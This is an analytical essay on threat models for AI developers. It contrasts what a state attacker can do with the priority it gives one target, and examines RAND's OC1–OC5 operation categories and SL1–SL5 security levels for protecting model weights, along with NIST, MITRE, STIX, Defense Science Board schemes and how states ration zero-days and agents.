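# Attacker priority and attacker capability in threat models for AI developers

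## What is the difference between what a state can do and what it spends on one target?

In computer security, a threat model is a defender's account of who might attack, what they want, what they can do, and which of them the defence has to stop. For a company that develops advanced AI systems, the most capable attackers are states, because an intelligence service can combine hacking with spies, bribery and a large budget. A state also has more targets than it can seriously pursue, so it ranks them. Attacker priority is where one target stands in that ranking, as distinct from attacker capability, which is what the state can do.

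A state might target both a regional manufacturer of industrial pumps and a laboratory that has trained an AI model the state badly wants and cannot yet build. It has the same hackers, agents and tools available for both. It might send the manufacturer a round of deceptive emails and go elsewhere if nobody opens the attachment, but keep a team working on the laboratory for two years, recruit an employee there, and tamper with a supplier's equipment before delivery. A list of the state's abilities would be the same for both targets, so it would be a poor guide to what the manufacturer will face.

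Capability is the most an attacker could do with all its people, money, tools and access. Intent is what the attacker wants out of an attack, such as stealing a design or stopping a factory. Priority is the rank the attacker gives one target among all those it could spend resources on. Commitment is what it actually spends on that target in people, time, money, tools and risk. An operation is one organised attempt against one target. Intent and priority are easy to confuse, but they differ in the example, where the state intends theft in both cases and cares much about only one of the thefts.

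Most public figures on state hacking measure capability. RAND's report on securing AI models (2024) collects several. American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, according to a *Washington Post* report, and the US Department of Defense budgeted at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020. Such totals give a rough idea of the most a state could do, but nobody can work out from them how much effort went into any one of the 231 operations.

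The laboratory in the example holds a set of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief still needs computers to run the model, at a cost that RAND put in 2024 at less than half a cent for about 750 words of text. He also needs the model's architecture, the structure that the developer fixed before training began, though RAND thinks he might infer it from the weights. The weights are expensive to produce and cheap to use, and they fit in files of a few terabytes. This partly explains why a state might rank such a laboratory high.

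A state can attack a target using a zero-day, a software flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about and so has had zero days to fix. The state's stock of zero-days is part of its capability. Using one against the laboratory counts as commitment because the state risks losing it, since the maker can repair the flaw if defenders notice it.

### Why "we face nation-states" is an incomplete threat model

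A developer that writes "we face nation-states" has answered only one of the four questions in a threat model, and only loosely. The phrase covers both a round of emails and a two-year effort. It leaves out what a state would want from this company and which operations the defence has to stop.

The last omission matters most, because no defender can stop every attack everywhere. *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013), a Defense Science Board task force report advising the US Secretary of Defense, concluded that protecting all American military systems from the most advanced attackers was neither feasible nor affordable. It recommended concentrating the strongest protection on nuclear forces and a limited set of conventional forces, isolated from the rest. If the Pentagon has to choose what to protect against whom, an AI company presumably does too. When a developer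 names only the actor it defends against, outsiders can't tell whether it has promised far too much or nothing specific.

### Rating the adversary

Security planners separated an attacker's capability from its interest in a target well before AI developers took up the question. In the *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), which the US standards agency NIST wrote mainly for federal computer systems, an assessor rates each adversary's capability, intent and targeting separately, each on a five-level scale. Targeting means how closely the adversary is focused on the organisation being assessed. NIST lists no later revision of the guide.

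| NIST scale | Top rung (very high, 10) | Middle rung (moderate, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Very sophisticated expertise and ample resources; can create its own openings for repeated, continuous and coordinated attacks | Moderate expertise, resources and opportunities, enough for several successful attacks |
| Intent | Wants to cripple or destroy a core function or the whole enterprise; minds exposure of its methods only where exposure would defeat the goal | Wants specific sensitive information, or control of computing resources, through a foothold inside; tries to avoid detection, above all in long attacks |
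| Targeting | Pursues one specific organisation persistently, using reconnaissance and earlier attacks, down to particular employees, suppliers and partners | Pursues specific high-value organisations persistently, using public information |

An assessor could score the two targets in the example roughly as follows. Capability is 10 for both, since the state is the same. Intent is 5 for both, since the state wants to steal information quietly from each. Only the targeting scores differ. The laboratory gets 10, while the manufacturer gets 2 because NIST's low level describes an adversary that picks a class of organisations and takes whatever opportunities arise within it.

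The scheme usefully lets an assessor record the difference, but the difference is easily lost because NIST prescribes no formula for combining the three scores. An assessor who takes the highest of the three gives both targets a 10 and discards the only score on which they differ.

NIST's intent column also can't substitute for a measure of priority. NIST based that scale on how much harm an adversary intends and how much it minds being discovered, with sabotage at the top and information theft at the middle and low levels. A state could want a set of weights more than any other target and still score 5 if it only meant to copy them.

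None of the three scales measures commitment directly. The capability scale covers the resources an adversary has, and the targeting scale covers how closely it watches and researches a target. A determined state will usually do both kinds of study, but an intelligence service can also study a company closely for years without devoting many resources to breaking in.

NIST comes closer to addressing commitment when it describes "threat shifting", the way adversaries react to defences. They can wait, choose a less protected target, add resources to the attack, or change their method. How far they go depends partly on the benefit they expect. If the pump manufacturer installs better email filters, the easiest reaction is to try another pump manufacturer. The laboratory may have no substitute, and in that case better defences could lead adversaries to commit more resources to attacking it.

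How much a state commits to a target depends on the target's defences as well as its priority. A state may spend very little on the target it ranks first if that is enough to succeed. The Defense Science Board found that the Pentagon's own test attackers, small teams with little time and tools from the internet, could disrupt military exercises so badly that the organisers had to reset them. An adversary facing such defences would have had no reason to commit its best people. An attack that used few resources against a valuable target is therefore weak evidence that the attacker does not value it.

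### Classifying actors and classifying operations

Many other schemes rate the attacker and little or nothing else. In Cyber Prep, a methodology from MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government, an organisation sets its level of preparedness by the level of the adversary it faces. The typical actor at the highest level is a nation's military, possibly with its intelligence service behind it. The result depends on what "faces" means. The pump manufacturer faces such an actor in the sense that the actor exists and sends it emails, but the actor does nothing close to the most it could do against it. MITRE also lists typical goals for each level, and a careful reader could use those to choose a lower one. But the goal at the highest level is to severely undermine or destroy an organisation's ability to do its work, which does not fit well with a state that wants to copy a file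 and leave the laboratory running.

*STIX Version 2.1* (2021) describes the actor in finer detail. It is a common language, published by the standards body OASIS, in which organisations exchange information about attacks, and it has separate vocabularies for sophistication, resource level and motivation. In the previous version, the sophistication vocabulary (section 6.11) has seven values, from "none", a complete novice, to "strategic", an attacker who can influence supply chains to introduce vulnerabilities. Separating skill from resources is sensible because a brilliant attacker may have almost no money, and a mediocre one may have a crime ring's resources.

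This splits capability into two useful parts, both of which describe the actor. An analyst filling in the state's record would enter the same values whichever target she had in mind. OASIS provides a separate kind of record for campaigns, so the language can describe particular attacks, but the sophistication label goes on the threat actor.

The Defense Science Board's own scheme is the most vivid of the actor rankings. It sorts attackers into six tiers by what they can do about vulnerabilities:

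- Tiers I and II use known flaws. Tier I attackers run code that other people wrote, while those in Tier II can build tools of their own.
- Tiers III and IV find new flaws. The main difference between them is scale, with larger and better organised teams, criminal or state, in Tier IV.
- Tiers V and VI create flaws in systems that were otherwise well protected, for example by altering hardware or software somewhere between the design office and the customer. Tier VI adds spies, blackmail and physical access, and the ability to do all this many times over.

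The board associated the top two tiers with billions of dollars and years of work, and named the United States, China and Russia as examples of countries in them. As an illustration, it cited a Soviet operation of the 1970s and 1980s that put listening devices inside sixteen typewriters at American diplomatic posts.

The board also recognized a limit of its ranking, noting that attackers in the higher tiers use the lowest level of technique that will achieve their objective, partly to hide their better methods. A Tier VI state that sends a crude phishing email is carrying out what the board elsewhere gives as an example of a Tier I threat. The report sometimes uses its six tiers to rank the attacker and sometimes to rank the attack, so the same state's ratings on two different days can be five tiers apart.

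In the board's account, Tier VI differs from Tier V chiefly in having the funding, people and equipment to run many of the most demanding operations at once. A single target faces only the operation aimed at it. The state's other operations matter to it indirectly, because a state that can run fifty elaborate operations instead of five can reach further down its list of priorities. The laboratory, near the top of the list, would face an elaborate operation either way, but the danger to a company in the middle, such as the manufacturer, rises with the number of operations the state can run.

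In 2024, RAND classified operations rather than actors, using the resources and capabilities available to each operation. The titles of its five categories name actors only as examples. One state can therefore appear in several categories, depending on what it commits to a given attempt.

A threat model that classifies only actors does not distinguish the manufacturer from the laboratory. If both list their attacker as "nation-state", either the manufacturer pays for protection it will never need or the laboratory settles for protection designed against a lesser attempt. An actor label is also slow to reflect changes in a target's priority. If the laboratory trains a much better model in March, the state is no more capable in April than it was in February, so its rating stays the same, even if the laboratory has moved from fortieth to second on the state's list of targets.

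Actor labels also mislead after an attack. Investigators who find only simple techniques may conclude that the attacker is unsophisticated, but a top-tier intelligence service has good reason to look that way. Conversely, a defender who identifies a criminal gang and plans for a gang's usual means will be underprepared if a state is backing it. The Defense Science Board warned that states may use non-state groups as proxies and give them access to better tools than they could develop alone. In principle, defenders can avoid both mistakes by asking what resources support the particular operation.

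It is hard to predict how much of its capability a state will use on one target. Budgets, past attacks and the size of its intelligence services give outsiders some evidence of what the state can do, but its ranking of targets is secret and can change quickly. A defender who classifies threats by operation therefore has to forecast a decision the attacker may not have made yet, while one who classifies them by actor can start from the available evidence. This is a fair reason to keep the actor in the threat model, as the upper limit on the capability any operation could use.

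## How does RAND's scale separate routine from top-priority operations?

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) defines five categories of operational capacity, numbered OC1 to OC5. They classify operations rather than actors, and each describes the people, time, money and tools behind a single operation. A leading state's routine operations fall into OC4, and the handful it prioritises most fall into OC5.

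| Category | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Prior access and infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access to the target |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far less expertise and money | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; no access to the target, except for insiders, who have a lot |
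| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions, including human intelligence and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure; state resources such as legal cover and the interception of communications |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of what is public | Years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access that a state has developed over decades; the same state resources as OC4 |

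RAND uses the headcounts as benchmarks for capability. An operation belongs in OC4 if it is too capable for OC3 but no more capable than 100 such people working for a year, so thirty people with unusually good tools could qualify. The categories are also wide. RAND describes them as thresholds along a continuum, and each figure is an upper limit, so an operation that costs $15 million exceeds OC4's budget and falls in the same category as one that costs $1 billion.

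RAND's definitions override the titles of its categories. The title of OC5 includes the word "priority", but the definition is based on people, time, money and tools. In effect, RAND sorts operations by the resources they use, and priority explains why a state would commit so much. An operation in which ten people broke into a laboratory within a few months would belong in OC3, even if the state behind it ranked that laboratory first among all its targets.

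Priority can move an attacker along the whole scale. OC2 includes capable hacker groups when they carry out untargeted or lower-priority attacks, and OC1 includes experienced hackers who attack everyone at once and see what works. The same gang could run an OC1 operation one week and begin an OC3 operation the next, if it found a victim worth months of effort. Nevo and colleagues give no example of a state below OC4, but their definitions allow for one. If a state sends a pump manufacturer a single round of deceptive emails, the operation is OC2, because one capable person could manage it in a few weeks. If the same state spent two years attacking an AI laboratory, using a recruited employee and a compromised supplier, the operation would be OC4 or OC5, depending on the size of the team and the quality of its tools.

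An attacker's capability limits how high its operations can rank on the scale, however much priority it gives them. A mid-sized intelligence service may make a set of model weights its top priority and still lack a thousand specialists, so its greatest effort would be an OC4 operation. RAND cites an allegation that North Korea spends about $400 million to $800 million a year on cyber operations, which is less than the ceiling for a single OC5 operation. A "top-priority operation" in OC5 therefore means the top priority of one of the most capable states, and a target can be a weaker state's top priority without ever facing such an operation.

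### The cost of a top-priority operation

The budget ceiling for a top-priority (OC5) operation is $1 billion, a hundred times the $10 million ceiling for a routine one. Nevo and colleagues estimated that the leading states can carry out routine operations more than 100 times a year. A state that spends the full $1 billion on one operation therefore gives up the money for roughly a year of routine operations. On cost alone, that makes sense only if it values the target more than everything it could get from a hundred routine operations.

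The difference in labour is smaller than the difference in budget. A routine (OC4) operation takes at most 100 person-years of work. The length of a top-priority (OC5) operation is defined only as "years", but if it took three, 1,000 people would put in 3,000 person-years, enough for thirty routine operations of that size. The top-priority operation would then have about $333,000 to spend per person-year, compared with $100,000 for the routine one. Much of the extra money presumably goes on equipment, research and access. The definitions don't specify whether the budgets include wages. If they do, $100,000 per person would leave an OC4 team little for anything else.

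RAND's budgets are round numbers, each 10 or 100 times the one below it, so they are best read as orders of magnitude. Most routine operations presumably cost much less than $10 million, and a top-priority operation might displace ten of them or several hundred.

Money and headcount alone don't explain why top-priority operations are so rare. The US Department of Defense's cyber operations budget for 2020, at least $3.7 billion, would have covered three at the maximum budget in a single year, and more if the cost was spread over several years. RAND also reports that the director of the FBI implied in 2023 that China has more than 175,000 hackers. An operation with a thousand people would use less than 1 per cent of that workforce.

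Other inputs in the definition of OC5 look scarcer. The thousand people need expertise years ahead of anything public and rely on access that took decades to develop. RAND adds that dedicated teams tailor their research to the organisation they attack. A state can't train those people or build that access in the year it decides it wants a particular model, so a new top-priority operation probably has to take them from another one.

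Nevo and colleagues write of a "handful" of OC5 operations without saying whether that number is for each leading state or for all of them together, or what period it covers. A developer can conclude that few targets face such an operation, but it can't work out its own chance of being one of them.

### The five security levels

For each category there is a matching security level, which is the protection a system needs to stop operations of that kind:

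- SL1 can likely stop amateur attempts (OC1).
- SL2 can likely stop most professional opportunistic efforts (OC2).
- SL3 can likely stop cybercrime syndicates or insiders (OC3).
- SL4 can likely stop most routine operations by leading cyber-capable institutions (OC4).
- SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations by the top institutions (OC5).

Nevo and colleagues word SL5 more weakly than the first four levels, where they predict an outcome. For SL5 they require only that someone could plausibly claim the outcome, and in 2024 they thought no developer could yet meet even that standard.

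The word "most" weakens SL4 too. A system that stopped nine routine operations in ten would fit the definition. If it faced ten such operations with independent outcomes, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 65 per cent (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The true figure would probably be lower, because a second team may fail for the same reason as the first. RAND notes that the more attempts of a given kind are likely, the higher the chance that one works. A developer that several leading states target at ordinary priority could therefore lose its weights without facing a top-priority operation.

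Each level also has a benchmark, which lists the minimum measures a system at that level would have. RAND left open which level a developer should reach and said that the choice depends partly on what the model can do and on whether attackers could get similar capabilities elsewhere.

### How RAND built the scale

RAND reports interviewing 32 experts in its account of its methods, but 31 in its conclusion. Of the 32, six were national security officials specialising in information security, six were prominent in the security industry, 14 were senior staff at leading AI companies, four were independent AI experts who had worked at such companies, and two specialised in insider threats. The six officials are the most likely to have seen a top-priority operation from the inside, although some of the others may have held similar jobs earlier.

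The team first drew up the five categories with the experts' help. It combined funding, expertise, workforce, infrastructure and prior access into a single scale, in which each category includes all the capacities of the ones below it. Developers wanted to match more capable models with stricter security, so they needed threats in ascending order.

Some attackers fit awkwardly on a single scale. OC3 contains both a criminal gang with a million dollars and a disgruntled senior researcher with almost no money, because RAND judged that a company would have to invest about as much to stop either. Because each level is meant to include the capabilities of the levels below it, the scale also implies that every OC4 operation has the researcher's access. In practice, a foreign intelligence service may spend months trying to get the access she was given on her first day.

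The team then listed 38 attack vectors, or routes an attacker might use to get at model weights, and sorted them into nine groups. It included a vector if it found evidence that someone had used it successfully. It also included vectors that most of the experts who commented thought were new but likely, and a few that several experts said states had used, although there was no public evidence.

Next, the experts estimated how feasible each vector was for each category, on a scale of 1 to 5. Each point covers 20 percentage points of the chance of success, so a 1 means up to 20 per cent and a 5 means more than 80 per cent. RAND showed the experts its tentative scores, asked for corrections, and held workshops where they could argue with each other. It dropped opinions that the evidence directly contradicted. Because some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, the final scores are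 rough averages, which the team called a conceptual "center of mass".

Most experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors, and the team encouraged them to focus on scores they thought were wrong. This is an efficient way to find errors, but a score that nobody challenged may be one that everyone agreed with or one that nobody present knew much about.

### Which attacks gain most from extra resources

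Comparing the scores for OC4 and OC5 gives a rough idea of what top priority adds. Of the 38 scores, 14 are the same for both categories, 18 are one point higher for OC5, and 6 are two points higher.

| Group of attack vectors | Vectors | Already 5 at OC4 | Unchanged below 5 | Up one | Up two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital security (four groups: unauthorised code, stolen credentials, flaws in access control, ways around it) | 15 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
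| Specific to AI | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Hard-to-get access to data or networks | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Physical access | 7 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Supply chain | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Human intelligence | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 38 | 9 | 5 | 18 | 6 |

Nine of the unchanged scores were already 5, the maximum, so they couldn't have risen. They include the scores for deceiving employees, using exposed credentials and exploiting individual zero-days. Nevo and colleagues scored these methods against a company with ordinary defences, where a routine operation already succeeds with each of them more than 80 per cent of the time.

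The pattern survives without those nine. Among the nine digital vectors that still had room to rise, six did, all by one point. Among the sixteen that had room in the last four groups, fifteen rose, six of them by two points. Those six are:

| Attack vector | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital access to air-gapped networks (networks cut off from the outside) | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Evasion of physical access controls | 1 | 3 | 5 |
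| Armed break-in | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Candidate placement (getting a chosen person hired) | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Organisational leverage (pressure on the organisation itself) | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Organisationally approved access | 2 | 3 | 5 |

On RAND's scale, a rise from 3 to 5 means the chance of success increases from about 50 per cent to more than 80 per cent. A rise from 2 to 4 means it increases from 20–40 per cent to 60–80 per cent.

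All six involve people, premises or isolated equipment. This is roughly what one would expect if priority decides how much a state commits. RAND points out that a state can use a software tool against many targets, at little extra cost for each use. It can't do the same with an agent who has spent two years getting hired at one laboratory, so it has to decide that the laboratory is worth the time. A developer that defends well against remote hacking but hires carelessly has therefore covered the routes where routine and top-priority operations differ least.

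However, the scores rise no more from OC4 to OC5 than from OC3 to OC4. In each step, 14 scores stay the same, 18 rise by one point and six rise by two. The average score is 2.7 for OC3, 3.4 for OC4 and 4.2 for OC5. These averages are crude, because each score stands for a range, and the OC4 scores had less room to rise. Still, the average gain is the same in both steps, even though the budget ceiling grows tenfold in the first and a hundredfold in the second. Against an ordinary company, at least, the last $990 million buys much less per dollar than the first $10 million.

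Of the 38 attack vectors, only a military takeover of the site requires a top-priority operation. Nevo and colleagues treated a vector as feasible for a category if its score was above 1. On that test, ten vectors are feasible from OC1 upwards, another five from OC2, 14 more from OC3 and eight more from OC4. The takeover first becomes feasible at OC5, with a score of 2. For the other 37, top priority changes only the odds of success. (The report's text gives the number of vectors that first become feasible at OC4 or OC5 as eight, but the scores give nine. The missing one may be the military takeover.)

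RAND's team assigned the measures against each attack vector to the lowest security level whose matching attacker category could feasibly use that vector. Applied on its own, this rule would make SL5 the same as SL4 plus protection against an army. It would also treat a vector with a 30 per cent chance of success just like one with a 90 per cent chance. The team also considered how measures work together and how many independent layers of defence a system needs, and it revised the benchmarks several times after talking to experts. The difference between SL4 and SL5 therefore rests mostly on expert judgement about how much harder the same vectors must become to use.

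### What the scores already assume

The estimates assume that the victim is an average technology company with only widely available security, equivalent to SL1. An AI developer that has reached SL3 would presumably do better against most of the vectors, so it can't use the scores as estimates of its own risk. The assumption also hides some of the difference between routine and top-priority operations, because both succeed against weak defences. In digital attacks, a thousand experts with knowledge years ahead of the public's might have a visible advantage only against a target that had fixed the easy problems.

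The one exception is for vectors that consist of overcoming a specific defence, where RAND assumed that the victim has that defence. Overcoming an air gap and overcoming a physical access control system are two such vectors, and both are among the six with the largest gains. Extra resources may seem to matter more for these two partly because the imagined victim was better defended against them. If so, the difference has more to do with how hard the target is to get into than with whether the attack involves people or premises. The three human intelligence vectors among the six fit this explanation less easily, since they don't obviously presuppose a particular defence.

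The scores also reflect the attacker's willingness to act. An attack counted as likely only if the target had a weakness, the attacker could exploit it, and the attacker would accept the cost and risk if the attack was necessary to steal the weights. An OC4 operation gets only a 2 for armed break-in, although a hundred people with experience in physical operations could presumably force their way in. The experts may have thought that such a team would fail, or that no state would let it try for a routine target. The increase to 4 could therefore reflect greater skill, greater boldness or both, and Nevo and colleagues publish no separate figures for the two. An analyst who lowers an OC4 score because the state might be reluctant counts that reluctance twice.

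It is also unclear which attackers the two columns compare. The experts' instructions referred to the actor in each category most capable of performing the attack. If the scores describe those actors, OC4 covers a leading state's routine operations, OC5 covers the same state's top-priority operations, and the difference between them is almost entirely due to priority. But a note under the scores refers to "a single arbitrary actor" from each category. OC4 also includes many less capable intelligence agencies, so if the scores describe arbitrary actors, part of the difference comes from comparing weaker states with stronger ones.

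RAND counts an attack as successful if it directly helps the attacker towards the weights, even if several more steps remain, so a high score is not a forecast of theft. The estimates also assume that a foreign state is acting in secret. RAND warned that companies would have a significantly harder time in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power against domestic organisations.

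The experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5. They also agreed more about digital attacks than about physical access, supply chains, human intelligence and hard-to-get network access, where RAND described their answers as "very varied". All six of the largest gains are in those disputed groups. These gains are the most useful result for a developer trying to understand priority, but they have the weakest support, and a different panel could easily have changed several of them by a point.

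The errors may also be unevenly spread. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The team therefore thought its assessments could be too low, since an analyst working from known cases would miss most of the advanced ones. It also scored feasibility as of 2024 and marked seven vectors whose nature it thought could change very rapidly (social engineering, password cracking and the five specific to AI), but none of these is among the six with the largest gains.

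### The same scale in 2026

Two years later, RAND reused the scale in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study of how developers could protect the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better, rather than the finished weights. The study reprints the definitions of OC1 to OC5 and SL1 to SL5 unchanged, including the dollar figures. It renames the original security levels "weight security levels" and adds five "insight security levels", each meant to stop the matching category of operation. Readers who see "level 4" in later work therefore have to check which asset it refers to.

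The study lists 44 attack vectors, 38 that it describes as inherited from the earlier report and six new ones. Its evidence came mainly from a May 2025 workshop, with ten experts in person and ten remote, and from later interviews with eight experts. The experts rated several vectors as feasible even for amateurs, including exposed credentials and former employees, because these depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. Some valuable techniques can also be explained in a short conversation. For this kind of secret, a state may be able to get what it most wants with a cheap operation, so the operation's category is an even weaker indication of how highly the state ranks the target.

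Readers can't repeat the comparison of OC4 and OC5 for these secrets using the published study. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues refer readers to an appendix for the full scores, but that appendix is about dividing information into compartments, and the list of tables includes none for the scores. The study's scores also might not be comparable with the 2024 report's numbers, because the experts for the newer study gave yes-or-no ratings, which the team added up and converted to a five-point scale, while the experts for the 2024 report estimated ranges of probability.

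The newer study blurs the scale's line between routine and top-priority operations in one place. The list of labels its team used to sort workshop comments gives "nation-state attacks" and "attacks with a large resource commitment" as examples of OC5. The second example fits the definition, but the first also covers routine state operations, which belong in OC4. A participant's remark about ordinary state hacking could therefore have been labeled as a remark about top-priority operations.

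Elsewhere in their study, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply the distinction more finely than the 2024 report did, by letting a developer set protection separately for each asset. They describe a developer that protects its weights at level 4 and its algorithmic insights at only level 2, partly because it judges that adversaries are more likely to target the weights, even though both assets face the same states.

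## Why does a capable state not use its best methods on every target?

A capable state holds back its best methods because it can lose them by using them, and because some of its people can work on only one target at a time. Most of these losses happen only if someone discovers the operation. Exposure cost is everything the attacker loses through that discovery, such as tools, agents, access and diplomatic standing.

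| Resource | What an undetected operation uses up | What the state loses on discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists | Their time, for as long as the operation lasts | Little, though they may have to change their methods |
| Agents in place | Usually nothing; an agent can report for years | The agent, for good |
| Zero-days | Nothing; the same flaw works on other systems that run the software | The flaw, once the maker fixes it and users install the fix |
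| Covert access | Nothing; a hidden foothold stays open until somebody closes it | The foothold, and often others built the same way |
| Leaders' tolerance for being caught | Nothing | Some of it, at least for a while |

Only the specialists' time runs out through ordinary use. Some of the best public figures on this shortage come from a classified American intelligence budget that Edward Snowden leaked. Gellman and Nakashima (2013) reported in *U.S. spy agencies mounted 231 offensive cyber-operations in 2011, documents show* that a $652 million programme called GENIE put hidden software, known as implants, into foreign computers and network equipment. In 2011 it had active implants on 68,975 machines, but its staff of 1,870 made full use of only 8,448 of them, or about 12 per cent. The National Security Agency (NSA), which ran the programme, could get into far more machines than it had people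 to work on.

The unused implants still had value. One intelligence official compared this kind of access to leaving a window unlocked so you can come back later. The NSA designed its implants to survive software and equipment upgrades, and in some cases one compromised device gave access to hundreds or thousands of others. A state with that kind of access has good reason not to risk losing it for a minor theft.

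Agents are scarcer than computer operations staff. The CIA's computer operations unit employed hundreds of people, while the budget listed the recruitment of "several new intelligence sources" among its notable operations. An exposed agent may also go to prison. American services sometimes sent people abroad to install implants by hand, but Gellman and Nakashima found that they much more often used software alone. This fits with services rationing the people they least want captured, although software is also cheaper and more convenient.

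Leaders' tolerance for being caught is the hardest of the five to measure. A US presidential directive of October 2012 required the president to approve military cyber operations that would disrupt, destroy or manipulate computers. The rule largely exempted the intelligence agencies, so it covered only some of the operations that might embarrass a government. A former senior official said that the United States was moving towards tools that were hard to trace to it. Such tools reduce the diplomatic damage from exposure, but they don't protect a zero-day, because a software maker can fix a flaw without knowing who exploited it.

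### Why routine attacks are cheap

RAND considers the marginal cost of one more attack much lower than the full cost, which includes developing the capability and the infrastructure behind it. People often estimate the difficulty of an attack from the price of the tools. RAND gives the example of someone who reasons that a flaw for taking control of the Chrome browser remotely costs $500,000 to buy or develop. For a state that already owns the flaw, the marginal cost is the relevant one. The NSA had software templates for breaking into common brands of routers, switches and firewalls. Most of the engineering cost comes with the first router of a given model, and the hundredth takes little more than an operator's time.

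This is why a leading state can carry out so many routine operations. But each use of a tool still gives defenders another chance to notice it.

Suppose that replacing a flaw costs $500,000 and that each time the state uses it, there is a 2 per cent chance that it will be discovered and lost. Each use then has an expected cost of $10,000, before counting the operator's time. Against a target with alert defenders, the chance of discovery might be 20 per cent, which would raise the expected cost to $100,000. (Both percentages are invented.) The state might accept that cost for an AI laboratory but not for a pump manufacturer. If a deceptive email would work on both, it has no reason to risk the flaw on either.

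A state that uses the same flaw in several places loses more than the price of a replacement when the flaw is exposed. If thirty other operations depend on the flaw, one careless intrusion can endanger all of them.

But the chance of discovery may often be small. RAND notes that most advanced attackers persist for years before anyone finds them. A state that expects to stay hidden can risk using good tools on fairly ordinary targets. The risk of exposure therefore restrains a state most when defenders are watchful or the tool is hard to replace.

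### How long a zero-day stays useful

A state that saves a zero-day for a better target is betting that the flaw will still work when that target comes along. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), a RAND study by Ablon and Andy Bogart, examined how long such flaws last. Ablon and Bogart had rare access to data on more than 200 flaws from 2002 to 2016, about 40 per cent of which were still unknown to the public, according to Federal Times' *New study on software vulnerabilities could be resource for policymakers* (2017).

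The flaws had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years, but a quarter lasted less than 1.51 years and another quarter lasted more than 9.5 (SiliconANGLE, 2017). Some ended when the maker fixed them, and others when an upgrade made them useless by chance. Ablon and Bogart found no pattern that would let an owner predict which flaws would last. Severe flaws did not have shorter lives than minor ones, and The Intercept (2017) noted that flaws in widely available programs did not have shorter lives either.

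A stockpile therefore shrinks even if nobody uses it. At an average life of 6.9 years, a state that wants to keep 69 zero-days has to find or buy about ten new ones every year. An owner who can't tell whether a flaw has one year left or ten may prefer to use it now on a medium-priority target rather than save it, and a state with a large stock will sometimes use good tools on targets it doesn't care much about.

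Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* pointed out that the dataset behind these averages is small and may be unusual. The dataset also measured how often flaws became public, not how often another intelligence service found the same flaw and kept quiet. A state could therefore have lost its exclusive hold on a flaw years before the flaw's recorded death. An average over the whole collection can't show how much each use shortens a flaw's life, which a state would most need to know to ration its flaws well.

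The lifetime figures may also be out of date. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI is measurably changing how fast people discover and exploit flaws. This could shorten the life of a stored flaw and make new ones easier to find.

### Which flaws the United States keeps

In the United States, agencies decide jointly whether to keep a newly found flaw or report it to the software's maker. They do so through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which the government created in 2010 and kept secret until 2014. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* describes the procedure:

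- The agency that found the flaw sends a description to a secretariat and recommends keeping or disclosing it.
- The secretariat tells the other agencies within one business day. They have five days to say how either choice would affect their operations.
- If the agencies can't agree, a review board votes. Its members include the NSA, the CIA, the military's Cyber Command and the departments of Justice, State, Energy and Homeland Security.
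- If the board votes to disclose, the agency has seven business days to do it. If the board votes to keep the flaw, it looks at the question again each year, and sooner if criminals or foreign states start exploiting the flaw.

The board can also formally ration a flaw by keeping it secret but limiting how the government may exploit it. In a statement on the process, the White House said the government keeps some flaws to preserve "some select capability for action against extremely capable actors". Keeping a flaw secret puts the country's own companies and citizens at risk even if nobody is using it, because they run the same software.

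It is hard to tell how many flaws the government keeps. The *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* from ODNI, the office that oversees the American intelligence agencies, reports that the government disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023. Of these, 29 were new submissions and ten were flaws from earlier years that the board had reconsidered. The government had previously claimed to disclose more than 90 per cent of the flaws that went through the process. If this was also true of the new submissions in 2023, it kept at most about three of them.

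That would be a tiny stockpile, but not every flaw goes through the process. Agencies don't have to submit flaws they buy under a non-disclosure agreement or receive from a foreign government under a memorandum of understanding. In 2013 the NSA set aside $25.1 million for additional covert purchases of flaws. At RAND's illustrative price of $500,000, that would have bought about fifty, although real prices vary widely and some purchases may have gone through review. The agencies have not always followed the rules either. Michael Daniel, who advised President Obama on cybersecurity, told Zero Day that only the NSA reviewed its flaws between 2010 and 2013, and did so internally. In September 2026, Daniel argued in *After the Flood* that the coming surge of flaws found with AI requires changes to the process.

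### How the United States ranks its targets

The United States has a written system for deciding what its intelligence agencies should pursue. FAS's *A New Policy on Setting Intelligence Priorities* calls it perhaps the most important administrative tool for managing American intelligence. The NSA internal newsletter article *NIPF–What Is It and What Does It MEAN for Intelligence Community Priorities?* (2003) described it at its launch as a matrix that links intelligence issues to particular places or organisations.

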